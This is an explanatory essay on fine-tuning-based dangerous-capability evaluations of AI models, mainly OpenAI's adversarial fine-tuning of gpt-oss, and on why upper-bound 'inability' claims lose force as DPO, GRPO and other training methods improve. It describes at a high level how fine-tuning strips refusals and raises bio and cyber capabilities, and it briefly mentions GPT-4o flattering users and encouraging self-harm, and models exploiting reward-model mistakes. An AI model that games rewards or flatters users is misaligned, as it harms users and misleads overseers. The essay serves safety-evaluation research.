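# Fine-tuning methods invented after an evaluation, and how long upper-bound claims about a model stay valid

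## Fine-tuning, capability tests and the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a chosen task or domain. Companies and hobbyists use it to make a general language model better at translation, programming or writing medical notes. AI developers also use it to test safety. Before releasing a model, a developer may train it as intensively as possible in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and measure how good it gets. If the score stays low, the developer argues that nobody else will bring the model to a dangerous level either. But the developer runs the test with the methods, data and budget available at the time, and people who obtain the model can keep retraining it for years.

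### From raw text to a file of weights

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the model's output closer to a target. When training ends, the developer has the weights in a set of files, and anyone who has those files can run the model and train it further.

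The first and by far the largest stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it is awkward to use because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains. Given the line "Write a poem about the sea", it may well continue with another homework question instead of a poem.

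Post-training is all training after pre-training, whoever does it. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe publishing the smaller of their two Swiss Apertus models, with 8 billion weights, as five separate downloads. One is the base model, and the others are the same model after each successive stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, training on which answers a judge prefers, and a last round of training towards a published charter of values. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can continue training from any of the five. Someone who wants a different model from the one the developers intended can start from the base model instead of the final version.

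### Two basic ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the answers. Suppose a teacher wants a model that solves arithmetic word problems and shows its working. The teacher collects a few thousand problems with worked solutions, and training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce each solution when given the problem. After enough examples, the model sets out its solutions to new problems in the same way. The method needs someone who can write good solutions, and it pushes the model towards that person's approach, even where another would suit the model better.

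Reinforcement learning doesn't need written solutions. The trainer supplies problems and a way of scoring attempts. One problem might be to work out how long a train travels if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. The model produces, say, sixteen attempts, a program checks which ones give the answer 85 minutes, and training makes those attempts more likely and the others less likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result.

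*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes reinforcement learning as reshaping the attempts a model already makes, so it cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs. If all sixteen answers about the train are wrong, there is no success to build on. When the result is poor, it is therefore hard for a safety tester to tell whether the model lacks the ability or just never happened to succeed during the run. For this reason, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early and influential account of how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for showing that a model cannot do something. It recommended ideally using reinforcement learning as well, but gave failures under reinforcement learning less weight as evidence.

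### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause serious harm. Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether an AI system can use a web browser to open an account on an online labour marketplace, as a proxy for surviving and earning money on the internet by itself. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player has to find a string of characters (the flag) hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. These challenges are easy to score because the player either finds the flag or doesn't.

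The same weights can get very different scores depending on how hard the evaluator works to bring out the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and it can include careful prompting, giving the model tools such as a browser, adding software that lets it plan and act over many steps, and fine-tuning it on similar tasks. A low score after poor elicitation is only weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

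Developers compare the results with capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve AI developers' safety policies by the evaluation organisation METR, defines these as levels at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. One of these policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. A model reaches its "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that they couldn't get elsewhere and that allows them to create known biological threats. Tests don't measure this directly, so someone has to decide what score on which proxy tasks corresponds to "meaningful help", and then argue that a model below that score is safe to release.

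This is an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. It is one type of safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, which the nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work one through for cyberattacks. In simplified form it goes like this:

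1. The claim to establish is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer picks out the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. In the worked example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier up, could. If the model cannot manage even this, more demanding attacks are unlikely to be a concern.
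3. Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges stand in for the real activity, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
4. Experiments or expert estimates establish how well non-experts and apprentices do on the challenges without the model. The apprentice's level becomes the line not to cross.
5. The developer tests the model, alone or with people using it, and shows that the testers did not under-elicit it.
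6. The results fall below the line. So the model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level, the other scenarios come out the same way, and cyber risk is no obstacle to release.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an experiment are less motivated than real attackers, and that an evaluator under commercial pressure may favour tasks on which the model happens to do badly. The fifth step has a more basic difficulty, because an inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and testing gives only a lower bound. One success proves that a model can do a task, but however many testers fail, somebody else might have succeeded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, makes the same point about behaviour in general, stating that the worst that testers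 find is only a lower bound on the worst that is possible.

One reason to rely on inability arguments is that the alternatives require more. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the options with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is in jail (control, where restrictions prevent the harm), if the robber chooses not to steal (trustworthiness), or if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). For AI, the control and trustworthiness arguments both assume that the weights are secure, since anyone with the weights can remove the restrictions or train away the good behaviour. If a developer plans to release the weights publicly, the safety argument therefore has to rest almost entirely on inability. That inability may be temporary, since infants learn to walk and a model may gain capabilities through later fine-tuning.

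Developers of the strongest closed models, whose weights are kept private, are already losing the ability to argue that their models cannot do something dangerous. The Singapore document notes that several developers can no longer rule out "High" biological risk, and that some report the same for cyber risk. These developers now rely on safeguards instead. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and their developers cannot rely on the same safeguards. The inability argument therefore matters most for open-weight models that are approaching the risk thresholds, since nobody can recall them after release.

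### Who can retrain a model, and for how long

Testing only the version a developer plans to release can understate what the model can do, because that version will usually have learned to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of what gpt-oss could do after hostile retraining, calls testing only the released version a "key flaw" of earlier practice. People outside the company can fine-tune the refusals away, and they can also train the model to be better at the dangerous task than it was before.

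Outsiders come to fine-tune a model by three routes, which leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model file. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that people can then modify the model arbitrarily, use it without oversight and spread it irreversibly. They contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded over 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but not anyone who already has a copy or knows where to find one.

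**Hosted fine-tuning.** Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The developer also decides which training methods to offer, so a method invented later can be used on the model only if the developer adds it. The developer can inspect the uploaded data and shut the service if something goes wrong. Even so, Casper and colleagues mention that several research teams have got harmful behaviour out of models through such services.

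Someone who steals the weights of a closed model has the same technical freedom as a person who downloads an open model, and probably has a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer whose only safety argument for a closed model is that it cannot do something dangerous has to assume either that nobody will steal the weights or that the argument would still hold after a theft.

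If a model's weights are published or stolen, an inability argument has to hold for the future as well as for the day of release. Clymer and colleagues explicitly require that the model remain incapable of the proxy tasks even as people modify it during deployment. They see two ways to support this claim. The developer can monitor the model and withdraw it if its abilities grow, which works only while the weights are secure. Or the developer can forecast later gains and show that the model would still be below the danger level with them. A developer who publishes weights can use only the second method, and Goemans and colleagues accordingly ask for a more future-proof case when a system can be copied and passed on.

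Some versions of the claim go further. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs it with the observation that safety training makes the model refuse across the tested scenarios. That observation does not support the claim, because refusal training is among the first things a hostile modifier would undo. The claim also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, which no evaluator can have tried. Goemans and colleagues propose a more modest standard, that elicitation should ideally stop only when no approach known to the evaluators at the time would predictably bring large improvements.

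Evaluators' knowledge of fine-tuning changes quickly. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues treated supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard. A year later, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to raise the capabilities of gpt-oss, and its brief trial of supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity had very little effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements in AI since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power while the model is in use, rather than from larger models alone. An outsider could later apply such methods to an older model's weights.

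A model's weights file doesn't change after release, and some of its limits may be permanent. An evaluator who finds a low score has to judge how much of the shortfall comes from the weights and how much from the methods available at the time. How long does an upper bound based on one year's methods remain valid as new methods appear?

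## How a developer's fine-tuning result becomes an upper bound, and why the bound has a date

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to find out how capable it can become searches through combinations of training method, data, tools and computing power, then reports the best score. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning run can vary in its algorithm, length and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). The choice of training data also matters a great deal. Trying every combination would take too much computing power, so the search is always incomplete and the best score is only a lower bound on how capable the model can become. To treat that score as an upper bound, the evaluator has to assume that no outsider who matters will search better.

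### The claim as a maximum

Call one combination of method, data, tools and computing power a training plan, and let s(r) be the model's score on the proxy tasks after somebody has carried out plan r. If T is the set of plans the evaluator tried, the evaluator's result is

E = the maximum of s(r) over all plans r in T.

What outsiders can reach depends on the plans they know and can afford. For a time t and a budget B, their best possible result is

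Best(t, B) is the maximum of s(r) over all plans r that outsiders know at time t and that cost no more than B at that time.

The upper-bound claim is that Best(t, B) ≤ E for as long as people can use the model. The claim has to include the budget B because an outsider with unlimited money could train an entirely new model, and the maximum would then no longer depend on the model under test.

More trials can raise E but can't prove the inequality. It follows only if, for every plan a relevant outsider could carry out, one of the evaluator's plans did at least as well. Nobody can check this plan by plan, so developers argue for it indirectly, by comparing the evaluator's skill, data and money with those of likely attackers.

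*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes simulated tampering as a way to get "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. Strictly speaking, harder fine-tuning raises the lower bound, and the result is an upper bound only if the simulated attacker is at least as capable as real ones.

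Some official rules and company policies state the premise explicitly. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match the capabilities of potential misusers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind defines the target as the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach. It concedes that some further improvement will always be possible and doesn't say how much effort is enough. Assessors can still ask a developer to justify how its elicitation effort matches that of attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this point because its policy tied elicitation effort to attackers' resources but didn't specify those resources.

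All of these standards compare the evaluator with attackers at a particular time. Published methods stay known and copies of public datasets stay in circulation, so outsiders in 2027 will still know every plan they knew in 2025, along with whatever they have learned since. If computing gets no more expensive, they will also still be able to afford every plan they could afford in 2025. Adding plans to a set cannot lower its maximum, so Best(t, B) cannot fall as t grows. (A chip shortage could temporarily break this rule by making some plans unaffordable.) E stays fixed at its value on the evaluation date. An upper-bound claim that was true on that date can therefore become false later, and under these assumptions it then stays false.

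We can't infer from this how fast the maximum rises, or whether it rises at all for a given model, though it has risen for some. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, reports that people have drawn out previously hidden capabilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. An evaluator who publishes a bound should therefore give the date, methods and budget along with the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about one test configuration.

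### A higher score or a cheaper one

Outsiders can exceed the bound by finding a better way to fine-tune the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics with a budget of $1 million, gets it to 55% on a hard test, and claims that nobody with that budget will do better. A year later, somebody publishes a training method that brings the same model to 63% for the same money. The developer's claim is false whether its search missed something or the method didn't exist yet.

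The claim can also fail without anyone setting a new record. Suppose a large laboratory already knew how to bring the model to 72%, but only by spending $20 million. The claim covers budgets up to $1 million, so this result doesn't contradict it. If the same training later costs a twentieth as much, it comes within the budget and the claim fails. A developer who watches only for record scores would miss the fall in price.

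For danger thresholds, the number of people who can get a given score from a model often matters as much as the score itself. A capability that only a handful of large companies can bring out poses a different problem from one that any competent programmer can bring out. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who don't change the weights, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams that can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own team. An upper-bound claim might hold for skilled developers but not for professional teams.

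With open weights, however, these groups can use each other's work. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered version, which ordinary users can then download and run. A team that has raised the model's capabilities can do the same. Once one such copy is public, others can reach its score for roughly the cost of a download instead of the cost of the training. A budget limit in an upper-bound claim is therefore only secure if nobody with a larger budget publishes the model they make.

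### Clymer's bounding adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Clymer on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains when a test team can stand in for attackers. The developer replaces the people it cannot trust with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as dangerous as the people it represents. If this team cannot get dangerous performance out of the model, the real attackers presumably can't either. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, because the team probably has more members than there are such terrorists and each member is probably more skilled.

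The comparison works for what Clymer calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same, so the developer only has to compare the labour and skills of two groups. With an open-weight model, training methods and supporting software may improve a great deal while people are still using it. The developer then has to represent more than a fixed set of attackers, because those attackers may be able to use anything that researchers anywhere discover. Clymer thinks a developer probably cannot assemble a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community.

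Clymer replies that the hundred contractors can't match the entire open-source community but don't need to. When that community publishes a better way to fine-tune models, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so they remain competitive with the people they stand in for.

This is a good argument about the team, but it does not extend the team's old results to new methods. If the contractors tested a model in January and somebody publishes a better method in June, their January score still comes from a search that did not include that method. They have to test again before they can say anything about the model under the new method. Clymer's own proposal is to treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones and repeat the evaluation as conditions change.

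Repeating the evaluation has the same limit as the monitoring that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer can restrict the model after a bad result only while the weights are secure. With an open-weight model, the developer can only learn from a test in June that the old bound has failed, and perhaps warn the people who would have to defend against misuse. The argument also assumes that attackers learn their methods from public sources, which would not be true of a group with its own unpublished method.

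### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss study of August 2025 is the fullest public example of such a claim. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a strong reinforcement learning system, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. This attacker could do a great deal of extra training on gpt-oss but could not build a model of similar quality from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), however, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. Most of the barrier to building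 such a model would therefore have to come from expertise, data and the cost of failed attempts.

The researchers then acted as attackers, using OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement-learning techniques to fine-tune gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because the model was far from the threshold there and they thought a little extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. In biology and cybersecurity, they expected targeted gains rather than a dramatic shift, since gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release.

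The biology fine-tuning combined public and in-house datasets, web-browsing tasks, training against refusals, and synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model trailed human experts most. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

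OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below the "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. It was usually the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. On one test it was level with Kimi K2, and on another the differences were within the noise. The researchers had not fine-tuned any of the rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do and so overstates gpt-oss's lead.

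Training barely helped in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The score on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain the difference between the two areas by noting that the biology gains came mostly from ending refusals and using a browser, neither of which helps in cybersecurity. The original model already never refused the cyber tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking.

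They also tried several other ways of raising the cyber score:

- They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and then again after gpt-oss had reworded those solutions in its own style.
- They let the model propose several possible next steps each time and choose the best.
- They gave it repeated attempts at the same challenge.

None of these added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. In biology, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help.

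### What 367 attempts means

Repeated attempts deserve a closer look, because an attacker may only need to succeed once. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate how far persistence alone could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent of each other. If α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so k attempts count as only k^α independent ones. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, reaching a 75% chance of success overall takes 28 attempts if they are independent, but about 730 if α is 0.5.

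For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts. The estimate, which Wallace and colleagues call naive, assumes that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the range of an ordinary test. They suggest that a well-funded group searching public source code for flaws might make that many attempts, since it can work undisturbed on its own machines. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

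So repeated attempts could raise the score substantially without any new training. OpenAI treats this as a matter of cost and practicality, so this part of the bound depends on what an attempt costs and how well a target can detect repeated failures.

### What OpenAI and METR left open

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data was fairly small and patchy. It covered cryptography puzzles well, for example, but had no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their agents worked with a basic browser or terminal, although other researchers have had better results with systems that track progress and hand tasks to sub-agents. They also did no further pre-training, which might have given the model knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

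When OpenAI originally trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, yet the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that adding the data back may bring no quick gains. This supports the bound only weakly, because it is one comparison between two models that also differ in other ways.

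OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area even after this fine-tuning. The model card describes the biology tests behind this conclusion as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but calls the capture-the-flag results likely "lower bounds" because better elicitation could raise them substantially. Both descriptions make sense given the missing premise, but a reader who sees only one of them will get the wrong impression.

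Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods. METR's published account, METR (2025), is more informative than most such reviews, although METR wrote it under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve it. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR's table lists 8 as carried out, and its text describes another, a request for clear criteria for "High", as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds internally in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how far below them gpt-oss was.

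METR also explains that the test on finding errors in laboratory protocols mattered so much because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already passed the expert level. If o3 stayed below "High" largely because of this skill, the case for gpt-oss also depended on it. A later method that improved only this skill could weaken the bound more than one that raised all the other scores.

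For the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. It also did not consider what might happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker raised the model's capabilities, by accident or on purpose. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights.

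That is a significant gap. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, because one such actor can supply everyone else. OpenAI's budget limit makes the test manageable, but the start-up example shows how an attacker with almost no budget could get around it.

### Which premises can age

**The training methods** are the premise most obviously tied to August 2025. OpenAI used the best reinforcement learning it had, so its result doesn't cover later improvements. The cybersecurity failures make this more worrying than the small gains suggest. If the model failed mostly because it managed time and tools badly, a better general method for training agents could raise its cyber score even if nobody was trying to improve its hacking. Wallace and colleagues found the same failures reassuring. They reasoned that a model with so much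 general training had little left to gain from cyber-specific training, which was a fair conclusion about the methods they had.

Training data changes too. OpenAI used o3 to write its synthetic biology exercises, and anyone repeating the work later can use a stronger model. Security firms and research laboratories also keep collecting specialised data, so the gaps that Wallace and colleagues list may close.

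Tools can improve without any change to the model's weights. A later program for managing an AI agent may keep better notes, divide up the work or check results more carefully, and a user can connect it to an old model in an afternoon. Several of the failures in the cyber tests involved planning and tool use, so the software around the model may have caused part of the low score.

Prices affect both the seven-figure budget and the 367 attempts. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight releases, finds substantially lower advertised prices for using some open-weight systems. It compares systems and doesn't track prices over time, so it cannot show how quickly this premise becomes outdated. It also notes that these prices exclude the computers, the operators' labour and access to a target. A fall in advertised prices would therefore widen the group of possible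 attackers by less than the prices alone suggest.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the study. These stronger rivals helped OpenAI's case by making gpt-oss look less exceptional. In the version of the study published at a 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited, which is a claim about gpt-oss relative to other available models. Better rivals can strengthen that claim without lowering the score that gpt-oss itself can reach.

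Some facts about the model and its evaluation will not change. The knowledge stored in the released weights will always end in June 2024, although a browser can supply newer facts. The scores OpenAI reached with the model are a permanent lower bound, since no later discovery can show that the model was unable to reach them. The scores of the human experts who took the same tests are also fixed. The threshold for danger, however, can rise or fall. Tse and colleagues argue that it should depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack, so better defences could make a given score less alarming.

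### How much time a developer's lead buys

OpenAI's internal training methods, which the model card calls "field-leading", may have been ahead of anything public. If so, OpenAI had already tried methods that outside attackers did not yet know, and public methods would need time to catch up before they could beat its result. This is the best reason to expect a bound to hold for some time after its evaluation date.

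Nobody has measured this lead directly. The closest available figure is the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones, which Casper and colleagues put at 6 to 12 months, based on estimates they cite. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* finds signs that the gap has since narrowed. The lag between models is only a rough guide to the lag between methods, because closed developers also have more computing power and data. An outsider might know a method for months before having the resources to build a frontier model with it, but fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer resources. The lead in fine-tuning methods could therefore be shorter than the lead in models. If OpenAI's lead in methods was nine months in August 2025, the bound would have covered public methods until about May 2026.

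A smaller developer may have no lead. If it tests its model with methods that are behind the public ones, outsiders can beat its result on the day of release. Even OpenAI's lead was mainly in training methods. A security company with years of its own incident records might have better data, and an outside team might try an approach OpenAI had never considered.

OpenAI's lead is also hard for independent researchers to verify, because OpenAI published only a high-level description of its fine-tuning, partly to avoid helping attackers. Publishing the full method would let independent researchers check whether it was ahead of what outsiders could do, but it would also give outsiders the method and end the lead.

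## New training objectives: preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Training adjusts a model's weights to increase some quantity, called the training objective, such as the probability of a written solution or the score that a judge gives an answer. An outsider in 2027 may start from the same weights that a developer tested in 2025 but train them with a new objective that produces better performance. Direct preference optimization, published in 2023, mostly made existing results easier to reach, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which spread in early 2025, improved the results themselves.

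### Learning from human preferences in 2022

In 2022 the leading way to improve a language model after pre-training was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts.
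2. Labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how much people would like the answer.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

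The last step is a loop because each update changes the model, which must then write new answers. This step also needs several large networks at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy to keep it from drifting too far, the reward model, and a value model that PPO uses to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out.

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But few people outside large companies could run the process used to train InstructGPT.

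### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the reward model and the loop. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference copy, and r(x, y) for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the π that maximizes

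average of r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from π_ref).

The distance is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly the trainer penalizes drift. Mathematicians already knew the exact solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) rescales the results to add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical, so this formula alone is little help.

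Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward is now a log-ratio of two policies (models that choose actions, in reinforcement learning), plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. It puts the chance that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives a loss to minimize for each pair of preferred and rejected answers:

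loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63.

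With direct preference optimization (DPO), the trainer no longer needs a reward model, a value model or any new answers during training. A file of answer pairs is enough, and it can be a public dataset. Training resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning and needs little adjustment of settings. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue.

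For an upper-bound claim, the new method matters mainly because it takes fewer resources. It has the same optimum as the old one, so there was no strong reason to expect record scores from it. But an evaluator who had assumed in 2022 that small teams couldn't manage preference training would have been wrong by the middle of 2023.

Direct preference optimization is also limited on difficult tasks because the model learns from a fixed set of answers and gets no feedback on its own attempts. Developers still use preference training for tone and values, but reinforcement learning with checkable answers is now the main source of gains in mathematics and programming.

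### Scoring each answer against its group

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a person checks the model's answers, which makes it practical to train on millions of attempts.

One expensive part was still the value model, typically about as large as the model in training. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is called the advantage:

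A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1 … r_G) / (standard deviation of r_1 … r_G).

Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a cap on how much each token can gain from a single update.

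If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-weight model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a test of competition problems. They still used a trained reward model to score the answers, and they started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning in mathematics.

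### DeepSeek-R1, before and after

DeepSeek showed a much larger effect a year later. *DeepSeek-R1*, first published in January 2025, describes applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model from December 2024, without any supervised fine-tuning first. The reward came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct and the response was in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for these tasks because models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during long training.

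DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1, whose output is easier to read.

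The jump overstates how much a careful evaluator would have underestimated the model. The 15.6% is the base model's starting score, and serious fine-tuning with 2024 methods would presumably have raised it. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to give answers in the required form. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found such an effect in a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which often failed to finish with a final answer in that form. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, so each attempt took more compute. Even so, a fivefold rise from the same starting weights is far larger than the few points that OpenAI's extra experiments added to gpt-oss's cybersecurity scores.

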